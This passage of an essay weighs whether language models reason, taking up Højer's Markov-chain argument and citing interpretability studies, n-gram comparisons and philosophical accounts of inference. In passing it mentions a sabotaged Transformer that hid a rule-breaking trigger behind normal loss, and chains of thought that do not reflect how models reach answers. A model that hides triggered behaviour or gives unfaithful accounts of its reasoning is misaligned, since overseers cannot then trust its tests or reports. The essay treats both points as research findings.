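Lean can confirm that the proofs of October 2026 are valid, but a valid proof leaves open whether the model that found it was reasoning. On Højer's account, no output could settle that, because "reasoning" names a process and language models carry out a different one. His argument has four steps:

1. A language model with a finite context is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state and on chance.
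2. Any logic in its output is an approximate invariance of that chain, which comes from regularities in the training data.
3. Reasoning means thinking about something logically and systematically.
4. The model therefore does not reason, and "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample, is a better word for what it does.

### A theorem prover that is a Markov chain

A language model with a finite context window is a Markov chain whose state is the text in the window. Each token the model writes extends this text and so produces the next state, and the oldest token drops out if the window is full. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) works out the consequences of this description. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full windows, so nobody could write out the table of transitions. In the long run, the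 chain also approaches an equilibrium in which the prompt no longer affects the output. This has little bearing on logic, since a model normally finishes a proof long before the premises leave its window.

A language model with a fixed context window can be described as a Markov chain whose state is all the text in the window. Statisticians call such chains memoryless because the next state depends only on the current one. This doesn't rule out following an argument, because the current state includes every earlier step still in the window. A laptop is memoryless in the same sense if its state is the entire contents of its memory and disk.

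So does a simple theorem prover. Suppose a program starts with the statement A and two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". At each step, it picks one of the rules at random. If the "if" part is on its list of statements, it adds the "then" part. These are the probabilities of moving from one list to another:

| Present list | Next list: A | Next list: A, B | Next list: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
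| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program reaches C after four steps on average and writes only statements that follow from its premises. A program that jumped from A to an unrelated D would also be a Markov chain. The two programs differ in which transitions have probability zero, and the Markov property doesn't restrict which ones do.

Højer's second step also applies to the prover. Renaming the statements leaves the table unchanged, so the prover's use of modus ponens is also an invariance of a Markov chain. That description doesn't make it any less logical. If language models differ from the prover, it must be because their invariances are only approximate or were learned from data.

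They are certainly approximate, since a model that samples from its full softmax distribution always has some chance of writing D. But *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a product draws from it. Many products discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which puts zeros back into the table, though not necessarily in the right places. A product can also run each proof through a checker and show the user only the valid ones, and the combined system is still a Markov chain.

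Højer uses the Markov description as an illustration and grants that textbook Markov models are much simpler than modern language models. His argument rests on the training objective. He doubts that the added complexity changes anything fundamental, because training still optimises the model to give the most likely next token.

### What the objective leaves open

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the redescription fallacy to argue that because developers pretrain a model to minimise prediction error, the model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. They say this argument ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of how the system works.

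Scott Alexander gives a good example of the second mistake in the blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is next-token prediction because a line break is a token. They found that Claude represents quantities such as the running character count as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, though the loss formula contains no such curves or rotations. Alexander compares this to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, even though a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either.

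The comparison with evolution shows that an objective can produce a mechanism very different from itself. But evolution produced both the ability to do algebra and the knee-jerk reflex, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of mechanism training has produced in a given case.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a thing's function can change when its makers adapt it for a new use. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, and it became a toy when its makers adapted it for children, with colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and many people now use it as a lubricant. Its makers don't seem to have changed the formula for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues still consider it just a water displacer. They think LLMs are like Play-Doh, and are more than next-token predictors, because post-training optimises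 them to answer questions and give advice.

By that standard, a base model would be just a next-token predictor, so this argument doesn't help with Højer's claim about pretraining. And the dispute about logic concerns what a model can do, which is a separate question from what it is for. WD-40, for example, lubricates well whatever its makers intended.

Their other argument applies to base models too. A system trained on baseball and one trained on baking both predict tokens, so calling them token predictors can't explain why only the first is good at naming pitchers. It also can't explain why one model answers equivalent questions consistently and another doesn't.

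Some training data can be predicted well only through a kind of inference. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences from artificial languages, each in a new language. Since no language recurs, the model can't rely on memorising them and has to infer the language from the text so far, much as a good predictor infers an article's author from its opening. A model that predicts these sequences well must therefore approximate the results of Bayesian inference, although the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. This doesn't determine how the network computes its predictions, and the languages need not obey any rules of logic.

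The objective is nevertheless evidence about the mechanism. *Embers of Autoregression* argues that a system's training task, training examples and architecture all shape it. When people adapt a system to a new purpose, traces of the old one can remain. The paper used this approach to predict, correctly, that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. Højer could accept this far more modest claim, but experiments would then have to determine what the mechanism is.

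### No guarantee for unfamiliar cases

Højer has a better argument that doesn't depend on the Markov chain or the objective. Anyone can read the toy prover's code and see that it will be as reliable with a million statements as with three, because the same instruction handles all of them. With a trained network, we usually have only test results. If a model answers 300 questions in a row correctly, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1% on questions drawn in the same way. We can extend that result to a new form of argument only if the same mechanism handles both the tested questions and the new form, and the two sides disagree about whether it does. The small Transformer that researchers sabotaged shows the risk of generalizing from test results, since its loss looked normal but it broke the counting rule after every ungrammatical prompt.

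This is a strong reason not to infer general logical ability from a high score. But a model, like a child, may have the ability even though nothing guarantees it. Adults also make systematic mistakes. Millière and Buckner point out that people more readily accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion. They cite work by Lampinen and others that found the same bias in language models, which were also less confident on the problems that took people longer. If people reason despite this bias, a model with the same bias might too.

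We have long experience of where human reasoning goes wrong, but much less with language models, which change every few months. Evidence about how models work internally could partly make up for this lack of experience. If researchers knew that a model used the same procedure for familiar and unfamiliar forms, its success on the familiar ones would be good evidence that it would succeed on the unfamiliar ones.

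### How much simple counts can reproduce

Critics who stress models' dependence on training data expect to find less general mechanisms. In the version of this view that Millière and Buckner consider most sophisticated, models interpolate, succeeding on cases similar to their training examples and becoming unreliable on less similar ones. The simplest mechanism of this kind would look up what usually follows the last few words.

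Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely such counts match a Transformer's predictions. He trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4, and compared its predictions with those of n-gram rules. Each rule takes the last few tokens and keeps, skips or replaces each one with a wildcard, then counts what followed that pattern in the training text. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows those exact words, and another counts what follows "the", any word, and "dog". Patterns of up to seven tokens give 378 different rules.

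For each context, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. With the best set of rules, the chosen rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token 79% of the time, compared with 68% in a similar experiment with Wikipedia. Early in training, rules that use little context described the model well. As training continued, more complex rules gradually became the better description.

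The method behind these figures chooses the rule after seeing the model's prediction. Someone who had only the 378 rules would not know which one to use, and with so many rules, some will match the prediction by chance. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description of the predictions, not an explanation.

Like an average loss, these percentages also reveal little about the few tokens that depend on an inference. An n-gram rule with seven tokens of context can't connect "so Rex is" to a premise in the previous paragraph. Even when a rule's prediction matches the model's, the model may have made an inference, since a count and a deduction both lead to "animal" after "Rex is a dog, so Rex is an". N-gram rules can therefore show that much of a model's behaviour requires no inference, but settling the disputed cases requires a different method.

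### Logical steps inside networks

Researchers can look for logical steps in a network by changing its internal state and seeing how the answer changes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and 11 kinds of logical rule. In one prompt, A is true, B is false and C = (not A or not B), and the model has to give the value of C, which is true. In a second prompt, B is true, so C is false. The researchers copied the internal state at one layer and token from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer moved towards "true".

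The researchers also blanked out parts of the prompt at different layers. The facts mattered mostly in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle ones and the question in the late ones. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it isn't just a product of processing the prompt from left to right. In the middle layers, information about a variable's value moved from where it appears in the prompt to where the model needs it. The variable names were randomised, so the models could not rely on a fixed link between a letter and its value.

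The study covers only pairs of prompts that a model answered correctly both times. That was 75% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B but 35% for Mistral-7B when the facts came first. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so many of Mistral's successes could have been lucky. Chen and colleagues restrict their claim to successful cases and don't address failures. A network that has memorised the results for a small number of operators could also show an orderly sequence of stages, since "A or B" has only four combinations to learn.

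Hong and others traced how three language models process chains of "if … then" statements. Some attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, found the relevant rule. Others moved the information, processed it, or selected the answer.

Millière and Buckner discuss two further studies that bear on whether such mechanisms are general. Wu and others trained a Transformer on small programs in which variables refer to other variables. The model relied on shallow shortcuts at first, but eventually learned a procedure that worked for any names and values. Kim and others found a circuit for syllogisms in language models that did not depend on the subject matter, but other parts of the network could override it when a conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. If so, a model that answers wrongly may still have the rule.

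Before a network can apply a rule, it has to represent the premises in a way that preserves their form. "If P, then Q" and "if Q, then P" contain the same words, so adding up the lists of numbers for the words gives the same total for both. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem by pairing each word with its position. In their formula, the internal state is

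W (Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the list of numbers for a word and rᵢ the list for its role, such as "subject" or "the 'if' part". The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a table for each pair. W and b convert the sum of the tables into a vector of the right size. If P and Q have the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two roles do too, the sum for "if P, then Q" has 1s on one diagonal and the sum for the reverse has them on the other.

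McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to seven language models and tested one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, syllogisms, code and three grammatical tasks. When they replaced the model's internal states for the varying parts of the input with the formula's output, its average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. They could also edit one part of a state. When they used such an edit to change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, the model should have answered −34 instead of −14. Edits of this type worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90%.

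This is good evidence that the model stores and uses structure, but less direct evidence of logical inference, because the formula describes how the network represents the premises, not how it derives a conclusion from them. GPT-OSS answered only 76% of the syllogisms correctly to begin with, and the researchers had to specify the possible roles for each task. GPT-OSS has also had post-training, so the experiment doesn't isolate what next-token prediction contributed.

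McCoy and colleagues think networks are almost, but not quite, symbolic systems, a view they call limitivism. In one test, a separate network had to reconstruct a complex sentence from GPT-OSS's internal state at the full stop. It succeeded 71% of the time with the real states and 96% with the tidier versions produced by the formula, even though it had trained on the real ones. They conclude that the structure is present but noisy. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (October 2026) reported McCoy's comparison with a pointillist painting, in which the pattern appears only from a distance. The article doesn't name the study, but the description fits this one.

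The same paper offers Højer some support. Networks often handle familiar words badly in unfamiliar positions, which is odd if they represent words and positions separately. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce separate representations only for the combinations it has covered. Their test of new combinations can't rule this out, because the combinations were withheld only from the formula and the networks had already seen them.

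Researchers studied a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from its internal state, and changing that state changed its next move in the way the rules require. But according to Millière and Buckner, later work found that the model relied on many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than a single consistent procedure. Similarly, a model trained on logical arguments could represent the premises and use them without having a general rule.

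### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Part of the disagreement is about the definition of reasoning, and would remain even if everyone agreed about the mechanism. Højer writes that measuring his two invariances would only show how stable the model's probabilities are. Even a model that passed perfectly would not be reasoning in his sense, because his definition includes the word "thinking". Anyone who calls the toy prover's output "automated reasoning" is using a different definition, and no experiment will decide between the two definitions.

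Philosophers have proposed both stricter and looser accounts of reasoning. On Paul Boghossian's account, which Millière and Buckner discuss first, a person infers something only if they take the premises to support the conclusion. This requires something like beliefs, and whether language models have any is a separate controversy. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require only that a system apply a logical rule to sentence-like representations, whatever the representations are about. Buckner's own account is looser still. It counts animals' judgements of similarity as reasoning if the animals use a general procedure and not just memorised responses. Millière and Buckner conclude that the case for reasoning in language models is tenuous on the demanding accounts and increasingly plausible, at least in principle, on the looser ones.

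Højer's preferred word, "inference", doesn't avoid the problem, because Boghossian's condition applies to inference and logicians call modus ponens a rule of inference. The statistical sense of the word also blurs the useful distinction between valid and invalid conclusions. In Højer's terminology, a model makes an inference both when it concludes that Rex the dog is an animal and when it concludes that Mike codes in Java from the fact that his compatriots do, although only the first conclusion is valid.

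The disagreement about written chains of thought is also partly about what the word "reasoning" means. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another. A complete proof that passes Lean has such steps, whatever produced it. Whether a model's answer depends on the steps it wrote is a factual question. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and models trained on invalid or nonsensical steps sometimes did better than models trained on valid ones. For those models, the written text was not a record of how they reached the answer. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a written step by altering the step and checking whether the answer changes.

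Other disagreements also lead to different predictions:

| Experiment | If one rule covers every subject | If the model matches familiar patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the terms of an argument with invented words | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls |
| Train on a rule with some subjects and test it on others | The rule carries over | It carries over only to similar subjects |
| Disable the parts of the network that apply the rule to one subject | The model fails on all subjects | It fails on that subject and similar ones |

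Invented words are a better test of whether a model has learned a general rule than absurd conclusions are, because a model can have the rule and still make errors when a conclusion conflicts with what it has learned about real things.

Højer plans to train small Transformers on artificial text whose logical structure he controls, and to measure how that structure affects his invariances. Both sides would expect the model to become more consistent as the text does, so the training text would also have to apply a rule to some symbols and never to others to distinguish between the two views. The grokking experiments with invented facts came close to this design, and their models applied the rule to held-out facts when making comparisons but not when chaining two facts. That result fits neither column of the table, so a trained network may have a general rule for one arrangement of premises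 and none for another.
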